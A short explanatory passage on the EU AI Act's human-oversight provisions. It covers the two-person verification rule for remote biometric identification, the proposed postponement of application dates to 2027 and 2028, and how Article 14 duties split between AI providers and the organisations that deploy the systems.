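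The Act comes close to requiring an independent second reviewer for one use, the remote identification of people from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. But both may know what the system concluded, so their judgments may not be independent of it.

The Act was originally due to apply these rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and the member states then backed fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

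Article 14 mainly binds the companies that make these systems, and they can build a screen that hides the advice until the reviewer has answered. The organisations that use the systems have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Only these organisations can give a nurse time to visit the bedside before she answers, or pay for a second reviewer.
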